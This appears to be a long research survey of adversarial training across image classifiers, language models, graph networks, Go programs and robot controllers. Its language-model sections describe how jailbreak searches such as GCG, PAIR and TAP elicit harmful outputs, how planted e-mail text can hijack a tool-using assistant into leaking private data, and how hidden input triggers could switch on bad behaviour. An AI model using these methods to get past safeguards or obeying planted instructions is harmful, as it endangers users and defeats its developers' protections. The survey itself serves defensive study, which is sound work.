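Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more widely. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and the study used more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. They also varied the quality of the images by stopping the diffusion model after different numbers of steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID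 was 35.5 after five steps and 1.8 after twenty.

They modelled the loss of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term, $A/N^\alpha$, shrinks as the network grows, and the second, $B/D^\beta$, shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Poor image quality raises $B$ and $E$. Computation is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network means training on fewer images. The loss is lowest when a small shift from one to the other no longer reduces it, which happens when $\alpha A/N^\alpha=\beta B/D^\beta$. The best network size then grows as the budget to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the best number of images grows as the budget to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

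For good images, the fitted exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the amount of data. With 100 times the compute, one should therefore train a network about 9 times as large on about 11 times as many images. In a separate fit to the worst generator's images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger network.

By this measure, earlier work had trained networks that were too large on too little data. Using the same training compute as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They could also match the old record with 20% less compute. With more compute and 300 million distinct generated images, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. That was still the best confirmed result on RobustBench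 in April 2026, almost two years later. A method that adds a filtering step to the same network had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a better-adapted attack reduced its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training photographs per class, the best result was 42.66%.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated their formula, which predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 current GPUs busy for about 3,000 years. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the extrapolation covers almost nine orders of magnitude. I would treat the exact figure as little more than a sign that the compute required is far out of reach.

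The ceiling results partly from the formula itself, which includes a constant $E$ regardless of the data. A simpler curve without the constant, fitted to the runs on one generator's images, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, below the 0.56 that the formula gives as the lowest possible loss for that generator. The measurements alone are not enough to tell which is right.

A small experiment with people gives better support for the ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the network that scored 73.71% on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team tried to classify these attacked images and were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than on the clean originals. If people classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%, close to the level where the formula flattens.

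Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. The attacker's limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel was supposed to prevent this, but a change of that size can evidently turn a picture of a horse into something else, at least when the picture is only 32 pixels wide and the attack works against a robust network. In preliminary tests, training attacks produced invalid images too. Training on the strongest attacks within the limit would then sometimes teach the network to call an image a horse when people no longer see one.

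Invalid images explain why no classifier should reach 100%, but they explain little of the accuracy gap between networks and people. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. All of these percentages rest on weak evidence, because there were only three annotators and they came from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than the annotators, which probably inflates the human score.

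### Training on a billion images

CIFAR-10 may be too small to show the effects of scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, with attacks limited to 4 brightness levels. The previous best, from networks of at most about 200 million parameters, was 11.4 points lower.

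Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. The attack alters an image to move its vector away from that of its own caption and towards those of other images' captions. Training then updates the image encoder to undo this shift, while the text encoder's weights stay fixed.

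Most of the savings come from treating training as two stages. The long first stage uses shrunken images and very short attacks, and a short second stage uses full-size images and three PGD steps. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this scheme on a smaller network, trained only on ImageNet's own 1.28 million photographs:

| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
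|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels wide, 1 attack step | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 3 steps | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 1 step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | none | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Halving the width of the images cuts the computation to about a quarter and lowers robust accuracy by two points. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubles that stage's computation and brings no gain, which agrees with the earlier finding on CIFAR-10 that weak attacks suffice early in training. The second stage covers only a tenth as many epochs as the first but adds 13 points.

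The largest run took this approach much further. Wang and colleagues list its schedule in AdvXL's code repository as 5.12 billion training samples at a width of 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Over 99% of the samples were 84 pixels wide. Using 224 pixels for every sample would have meant processing almost seven times as many pixels in total.

These results suggest that scaling helps much more than Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent implies. But AdvXL used about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet provides, and they were real and varied, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues mostly used extra computation on the same small dataset. The comparison is consistent with Prach and Lampert's finding that data matter more than computation. However, AdvXL's record run also used a larger network, so the 11.4 points don't measure the effect of data alone. The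 71.0% is not comparable with CIFAR-10's 73.71%, because the perturbation limit on ImageNet is half as large.

AdvXL trained networks only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but the networks' robustness carried over to attacks with other limits. Robust accuracy was 70.4% under a Euclidean limit of 2, 14.2 points higher than for earlier networks trained in the same way. It was only 46.7% under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, but this was also a large improvement.

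Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, extended the use of generated images to ImageNet and reached 71.54%, apparently the best published figure there. On the 5,000 test images that AdvXL used, chance alone moves a result by about 0.6 points, so the two methods are practically level. The loss also swung up and down during training and led to overfitting. Wu and colleagues had to change the training procedure to counter this, so large amounts of generated data evidently don't solve the problem by themselves.

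### Why the gap to people persists

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that networks assign far too many inputs to each class. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled from this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident that the noise was, say, a cat.

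They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Variances of $(1,1,0)$ give an effective dimension of 2, and variances of $(1,0.1,0.1)$ give 1.4. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072. Real photographs of one class had about 10 by this measure and about 20 by another. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any image, so a small alteration should often be enough to move an image into it.

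Salvatore and colleagues support this with a calculation for ellipsoids in a space of CIFAR-10's dimension. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all of them. This effect is in the right direction but too small to explain by itself why attacks at the usual limit succeed, because changing every pixel value by 8 levels covers a squared distance of only about 3.

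Trained networks provide more direct evidence. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, though even the most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension than the set of real photographs. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other. The measurement also starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If the gradient has to move this noise only slightly to make the network confident, the resulting samples will keep nearly all of those dimensions. In that case, the measurement mainly shows that the network confidently classifies images close to random noise as cats, which is still a serious fault.

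Training on web images doesn't solve this problem. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinary CLIP model, trained on a huge collection of captioned images without adversarial training. The set of images it matched closely to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528. A caption of random letters gave about the same number.

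## What changes when the system is not an image classifier

PGD suits photographs well. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, one pass through the network produces the loss, and backpropagation runs from the loss to every pixel. Researchers agree on a limit of 8 brightness levels, and changes within it almost never alter the correct label. They can tell whether an attack worked by comparing two labels. Chatbots, software agents, graph networks, Go programs and robot controllers each lack some of these properties.

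### Text has no small changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it usually ends at a point between embeddings, which corresponds to no text. An attacker who inserts 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has $128{,}000^{20}$ possible sequences to choose from, or about $10^{102}$.

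The obvious way to adapt PGD to text is to take gradient steps in embedding space and then project each position onto the nearest token. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared PEZ, a method of this kind, with their own greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). They used both methods to try to make Vicuna, an open chat model, output each of 100 harmful strings word for word. PEZ succeeded with none of the strings, and GCG succeeded with 88.

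GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It appends a string of tokens to the user's request and scores the string by the probability the model then gives a chosen response. At each step, the gradient gives a linear estimate of how much each possible replacement token would raise the score. GCG takes a random sample of the most promising replacements across all positions, runs the model on each and keeps the best.

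The program has to run the model because swapping a token changes the embedding by a large amount, which can make the linear estimate badly wrong. Suppose a token's embedding is a single number $e$, the score is $e-e^2$, and the current token is at 0. The slope there is 1, so the estimated gains for replacements at 0.4, 1 and 2 are 0.4, 1 and 2. The actual gains are 0.24, 0 and $-2$, so the replacement with the highest estimated gain is the worst of the three.

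All these trials make the search slow. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that a 500-step GCG run against two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, or 513 per model at each step. They estimate that the attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

The search is also weak despite this effort. When Jain and colleagues also required the added string to read like natural text, it soon became less effective than the harmful request alone. Image attacks usually handle a second goal easily. Token search has improved since then. GCG has more than 30 successors, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have written search algorithms that outperform them.

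### Keeping a pool of attacks between updates

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found a way to use token search in training to protect a seven-billion-parameter model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. One GCG attack on such a model took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so 500 weight updates with eight new attacks each would need about 1,300 GPU-hours for the search alone.

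Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them throughout training. For each weight update, the program draws eight attacks from the pool, takes five GCG steps on each against the current weights, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a random fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

With these settings, an attack stays in the pool for about 250 updates on average and receives about 55 GCG steps, roughly a ninth of a 500-step run. R2D2 therefore saves computation partly by using weaker attacks.

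Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)}\Big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\hat x^*)+\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid\hat x^*)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\log p_\theta(v\mid u)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat x^*=\arg\max_{\hat x\in\mathcal{B}(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat x).$$

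Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful response and $\tilde y$ a refusal. The attack $\hat x^*$ is the prompt in the search space $\mathcal{B}$ that makes the harmful response most likely. The first term raises the probability of the refusal, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful response. The last term trains the model on ordinary questions $u$ and answers $v$ so that it remains useful.

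Mazeika and colleagues compared the result with Zephyr, a model built from the same base without safety training, and with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse. The table gives attack success rates. In PAIR and TAP, another language model writes prompts and revises them after seeing the responses.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the model itself | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
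| GCG strings found on Llama 2 and Vicuna models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Part of the improvement over Zephyr comes from ordinary refusal training. The success rate of unmodified harmful requests fell from about 65% to 14.2%. The lead over Llama 2 under GCG is better evidence for the method, because Llama 2 already refused almost all unmodified harmful requests.

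The GCG strings from other models never worked, so there is no sign of the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues detected with transferred attacks. But TAP still succeeded in most cases, so the model had learned to resist little beyond the kind of text that GCG generates. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several kinds of attack.

The loss in usefulness seems moderate. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model built on the same base model.

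R2D2 reduces the computation needed, but token search still requires a lot of it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated runs of the full model as one of the two main reasons adversarial training needs so many computing resources, along with updating so many weights. Many researchers therefore now alter the model's embeddings or internal activations during training instead of the text.

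### No agreed limit on the attacker

The search space $\mathcal{B}$ in Fu and Wang's formula has no standard definition. A limit on pixel changes makes sense when an attack has to escape human notice, but usually nobody inspects the prompts that reach a chatbot. Jain and colleagues point out that the attacker can write anything that fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead.

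A compute budget is a less stable standard for measuring robustness than a pixel limit. If someone finds a search algorithm that is twice as fast, an unchanged model becomes less robust under the same budget. Raising a pixel limit can only add adversarial examples, and gradient steps are no harder in the larger set. But allowing a longer string doesn't always help the attacker, because it gives the search more possibilities than it can try. In the experiment that also required natural-looking text, strings of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 34% for 5 tokens and 32% for 20.

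### Altered inputs with a different right answer

Reusing the original label is riskier for text than for photographs, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning. If an attack on a film-review classifier deletes "not" from "not worth seeing", the classifier should change its answer, and training on the old label would teach it the wrong answer.

Refusing a harmful request usually remains correct whatever text an attacker adds, but an addition can also withdraw the request or replace it with a harmless one. Training a model to refuse the harmless version would make it less useful without making it safer. A GCG search that rewards any agreeable first word may find such an addition, so Zou and colleagues instead aim for a response that begins by restating the harmful request.

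Refusal training can also affect inputs that no one has attacked. Jain and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refused everything, so they mixed such prompts into ordinary instruction data. They then also tried to lower the probability of the harmful response. When harmful prompts made up a fifth of the mix, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they made up a twentieth, it repeated a single token.

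The R2D2 loss may avoid this because its penalty fades as the harmful response becomes less likely, though neither team tested this explanation. For a harmful response with probability $p$, the gradient of the term $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 at $p=0.9$ and only about 0.01 at $p=0.01$. Minimising $\log p$ directly gives a gradient of 1 at every $p$, so the weights keep changing long after the response has become improbable.

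Mazeika and colleagues describe training against jailbreaks as an attempt to rule out certain outputs for any input, whereas training an image classifier against small alterations aims to make it smooth, so that nearby inputs receive the same answer. Under this definition, an attack on a language model need not preserve the meaning of an original input, but a person or an automated system has to recognise when an output is forbidden.

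### Judges that make mistakes

Deciding whether a chatbot's response is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually use a program or another model to do it. Mazeika and colleagues compared several of these automated judges with human labels. A search for phrases of refusal matched the human labels 69.9% of the time, GPT-4 with an earlier team's instructions matched them 88.4% of the time, and a Llama 2 model that they trained for the purpose matched them 93.2% of the time.

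The phrase search counts every response without a refusal as a success. On random harmless paragraphs it was right only 28.2% of the time. Changing only how much text the model is set to write can also change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

Such errors become much more common when an attack searches for prompts that the judge will mark as successful. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successful and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 100 useless prompts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. The program would then train the model on a failure that never happened. R2D2 doesn't need a judge during training, because GCG optimizes prompts to produce a fixed response. But that response doesn't guarantee harm, since a model can begin by agreeing and then give no real help.

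HarmBench comes with two judges, one that attack developers may use to guide their search and another reserved for the final measurement. PAIR and TAP had used the same judge for both purposes, which can inflate the reported success.

### Attacks written by people

When no algorithm could search text well, researchers asked people to write the attacks. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors rewrote passages until the classifier failed to block an injury, and the researchers added these passages to the next round of training. A software tool marked the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements.

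People understand what they write, so they can keep the injury in the story while changing everything else, and the label usually stays correct. Without a perturbation set, robust accuracy is undefined, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long it took to find a failure. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool, but people could still find failures. The time needed rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

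Jain and colleagues tried replacing token search with human-written prompts. They took harmful prompts from a large collection that people had written to test a chatbot, and mixed them into a fifth of a small model's training steps. After 500 steps, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%. With a GCG string attached, it fell only from 96% to 95%, because the human-written prompts had too little in common with the GCG attacks.

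Human effort may work better on a larger scale. Llama 2's developers used several rounds of human attacks, and in the HarmBench results Llama 2 resisted PAIR and TAP far better than the R2D2 model did. Its training also differed in many other ways, so we can't isolate the effect of the human-written attacks from these results.

### Adding and removing links in a graph

Graph neural networks classify each node in a network, such as a paper in a citation network, partly from the nodes linked to it. An attacker can add or remove links. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs that could be linked, so there are about $10^{50}$ ways to choose ten links to add or remove.

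Gradients are more useful for attacks on graphs than for attacks on text. An attack can treat each possible link as a number between 0 and 1, take PGD steps on these numbers and round the result at the end. Deciding which changes to allow is harder. Suppose a network labels a paper by the average score of its neighbours, and a paper has three neighbours with a score of $+1$. Four new links to papers with a score of $-1$ bring the average to $-0.14$ and flip the label. A paper with 30 such neighbours would need 31 new links. An attacker who can make ten changes to the whole graph therefore does the most damage to papers with few links. But a paper with more false links than true ones may really look as if it belongs to the other field, so a sensible perturbation set needs a limit for each node as well as for the graph.

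Early studies found that adversarial training did little for graph networks. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch and colleagues trace this partly to flawed tests. Usually, the network was trained on a graph that already included the test nodes and their true links, but not their labels, and the attacker changed the links afterwards. A network could therefore achieve perfect robustness by memorising the original graph and ignoring the altered one. Memorisation would not help it classify nodes added after training, such as a new paper in a citation graph.

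They therefore tested on nodes that the network had not seen. They also used more flexible networks, which learn how strongly nodes at different distances should influence each other, and designed an attack that stays within limits set for each node. With these changes, adversarial training became one of the strongest defences against altered links. The earlier failure came largely from the experiments and the choice of network.

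### Tool calls and sampling

An office assistant built on a language model might read an e-mail, write a command to search a calendar, read the result and send a reply. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can plant instructions in the e-mail that override the user's request. The loss would be high if the assistant sent private appointments to a stranger, but that loss has no gradient with respect to the e-mail.

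The gradient can't be carried through two of the steps. The first is the random draw of each token from the probabilities the language model computes. A tiny change in those probabilities usually leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally replaces it with another. The second is the calendar software, which is ordinary code that backpropagation can't pass through. GCG avoids the first problem by scoring the probability of a response that the attacker chose in advance. That works only if the attacker knows which commands would cause the harm, and it gives no way to predict what the calendar will return.

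An attacker who can't compute gradients through the system has to run the whole system and count successes. If one planted text works 10% of the time and another 12%, it takes about 2,000 runs of each before the difference is twice its standard error. By comparison, a single backward pass through a CIFAR-10 classifier gives the effect of all 3,072 pixel values. Training another language model to write attacks is one way to learn from success counts.

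### One result after hundreds of moves

A game of Go often takes more than 200 moves and ends in a win or a loss. If an attacker loses, the result doesn't show which move to change. The usual solution is reinforcement learning. The attacker is a Go-playing network that plays many games against a frozen copy of its target, and training makes the moves from the games it won more likely.

Such attackers can beat Go programs that are far stronger than any human. Many of them use a cyclic attack, in which the target builds a ring of stones, misjudges it as safe and loses it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made positions that contain the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the hardened programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat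 all of them.

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variants of the cyclic attack. The defenders had the right examples, but the programs learned to handle particular versions of the attack and missed the general pattern. The other obstacles can't explain this result, because the game has exact rules and outcomes that can be judged exactly.

### Small errors that add up in a robot controller

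*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn to run or hop. The controller reads numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and the attacker may change each by a small amount. For any single reading this is the same problem as for images, but the damage can come later, as when a slight error tilts the robot and it falls many steps afterwards.

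Some defences penalise changes in the current action but do not account for damage that appears later. Others train an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the controller, which roughly doubles the computation. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, estimates long-term damage using unattacked runs that ordinary training has already collected.

The method first computes how far any allowed change in the readings could move the controller's output. It uses these limits to calculate how much an attacker could lower the probability of each good action and raise that of each bad one. Then, for each step of a recorded run, it divides the action's probability under attack by its ordinary probability, and multiplies these ratios together to get the run's weight.

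Suppose a task has three steps and succeeds only if the controller chooses correctly at each one. The controller chooses correctly with probability 0.8 per step, which an attack could lower to 0.6. Without an attack, 51.2% of runs succeed. Weighting each successful run by $(0.6/0.8)^3=0.422$ gives an estimated success rate under attack of $0.512\times0.422$, or 21.6%. This estimate uses only runs without an attack, and it equals the true value, $0.6^3$.

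Over 50 steps, the weight of a fully successful run falls below one in a million, while a few runs with many wrong actions get enormous weights, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs. Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting short stretches of each run and gradually increasing the attacker's limit during training. They used small controllers, with two layers of 64 units, and limits of this kind usually become much looser in deeper networks.

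Each controller's score is its lowest total reward against any of 2,328 trained attackers. The last two columns show the most robust of five other methods on each task.

| Task | Advis, no attack | Advis, worst attack | Next best, no attack | Next best, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 5,781 | 1,624 |

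Controllers trained with Advis earned the highest reward under attack on all three tasks, but when there was no attack, they did much worse than the next best on Hopper and Walker2d. The lead on HalfCheetah is too small to mean much, and the results on Walker2d varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 1,500. With similar batch sizes, training with Advis took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.9 times for one of the methods that train an attacker.

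Many attackers were needed because a trained attacker's strength depends on its settings, such as its learning rate. When Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of one attack against six defences, the strongest versions against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another. One of the other methods had the highest reward on HalfCheetah without an attack, at 5,666. Its reward fell to 401 under the strongest attacker of one type and to $-89$ under an attacker of another type.

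## Attacking embeddings and activations instead of text

Token search is slow because every candidate has to be real text. Attackers who can only submit text are bound by this constraint, but a training program has direct access to the model's internals. It can alter the embeddings with projected gradient descent (PGD) and train on the result, even though almost none of the altered vectors corresponds to a token.

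In the earlier example, the embedding $e$ was a single number, the score was $e-e^2$, the current token was at 0, and the replacement tokens were at 0.4, 1 and 2. The best replacement, at 0.4, scores 0.24. A continuous attack that can move up to 0.5 from the current token stops at $e=0.5$, where there is no token, and scores 0.25. If the limit is wide enough to include a token, a model that resists every allowed vector also resists that token, because the highest score within the limit is at least the token's score. With a limit of 0.3, the attack scores at most 0.21, and a model that resists it may still fail on the token at 0.4.

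### Refusing under attack while staying useful

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) for language models in 2024. Fu and Wang write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\;-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)}\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\log p_\theta(v\mid u)$$

$$\text{where}\quad\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\log p_\theta(y\mid\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta).$$

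As in the objective for R2D2, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful response and $\tilde y$ a refusal. $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the list of the request's embeddings, and the attack can move the embedding of each token $i$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The first term, with weight $\alpha$, trains the model to prefer the refusal under attack. The second term trains it on ordinary questions $u$ and answers $v$.

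The first term directly lowers $\log p$ of the harmful response, as did the penalty that left Jain and colleagues' models repeating "cannot". Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut the loss off at a threshold.

They also proposed CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), a version that needs no ordinary questions. It measures how much more the attacked model prefers the refusal than the original model does without an attack, and penalises the squared distance between this number and a fixed target. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short, so training is less likely to make the model drift.

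The perturbation set contains only small changes to the request's tokens. GCG adds new tokens and PAIR rewrites the whole request, so neither attack is in the set. Any protection CAT gives against them must carry over from a different kind of attack.

### Cost, and transfer to text attacks

For language models that classify film reviews, He and colleagues estimated how much computation a training step takes. With Llama 3.1 8B, a step of R2D2 took about 3,750 trillion operations, roughly 20 times as many as the 185 trillion for a step of CAT. With two smaller models, R2D2 took four to five times as many operations as CAT. Fu and Wang's CAT runs on models with seven or eight billion parameters finished in 13 to 17 minutes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Part of the difference is because Fu and Wang updated only a small set of added weights.

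They then used 100 harmful requests to run text attacks on the models trained with $\varepsilon=0.05$. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge model rates the model's answer above an older model's, adjusted for length.

| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
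| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

With four other attacks included, the attack success rate fell in 35 of 36 combinations of model and attack. The drop under PAIR is more surprising, because PAIR still succeeded 48% of the time against R2D2. But the models became much less useful, and Mistral lost most of its win rate.

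The table compares CAT only with models that had no further training. Plain refusal training on the same requests, without any attack, might have produced part of the improvement. The classifiers from He and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because the undefended versions had already been trained on the same task. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded on 97% of inputs with no defence, 58% after R2D2 and 8% after CAT. On the two smaller models, CAT and R2D2 did equally well. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more training.

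### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer. Its prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a new input whose $y$ it has to predict. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples. In training, an attack moves the examples' embeddings by at most $\varepsilon$. In testing, it instead changes the last $M$ raw inputs by at most $\rho$ each, to imitate a jailbreak that appends text. Fu and Wang prove that the loss under the test attack is at most of the order of

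$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\;+\;\text{constant}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the first term, so training on embedding attacks gives some protection against attacks on inputs.

The case of one coordinate shows how this protection arises. Let the inputs have variance 1, let the prompt be long, and let the embedding multiply each input by $s$. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then becomes approximately

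$$\hat y=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}\;\hat w\,x,$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimate of $w$ from the examples. With $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the model halves every prediction. An attack that distorts $\hat w$ does half as much damage, but the predictions are also wrong when nobody attacks. At a very large $\varepsilon$ the model always predicts zero, which no attack can change, and the constant in the bound is large enough to cover the resulting error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model can become robust and remain useful.

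Under the formula, training could also weaken the attack by making the embeddings larger, because a fixed limit on the attack would then be relatively small. With $s=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, predictions shrink by only 1%. Fu and Wang did not test whether this happens in real language models.

They used the bound to derive an extra penalty on the variance of the singular values, since both very large and very small values make the bound worse. Results were mixed. On Llama 2, GCG success fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no change in win rate. On Vicuna, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR success doubled to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate dropped further, to 29.7%.

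These experiments provide little evidence about the penalty's effect, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight $\alpha$ of the adversarial term from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and less robust. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold had no clear effect on usefulness or robustness.

### Searching for an internal state

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed in 2024, applies the attack further inside the model. The program runs the input through the first $l$ layers, changes the resulting activations and runs the remaining layers on them. He and colleagues write the objective for a classifier as

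$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\tilde H\in\mathcal{B}(H_l(x),\varepsilon)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $H_l(x)$ denotes the activations at layer $l$, $\mathcal{B}$ is the allowed neighbourhood around them, and $f_\theta(x;\tilde H)$ is the model's output when $\tilde H$ replaces them. The first loss preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs, and $\lambda$ weights the second loss.

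An older proposal, relaxed adversarial training, gives a reason other than speed to attack activations. Some failures may have a trigger that nobody can find. For example, a model might behave well unless its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The model could check this by multiplying the factors, but no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Token search would never produce the trigger, and an embedding attack might not either, because it changes the input before the check.

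If a model checks its input before behaving badly, some activation has to represent the result of that check. A search over activations could set that activation directly, observe the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. The search is called "relaxed" because it drops the requirement that a real input exists. But it may find activations that no input can produce, and training against those could make the model less capable without any benefit.

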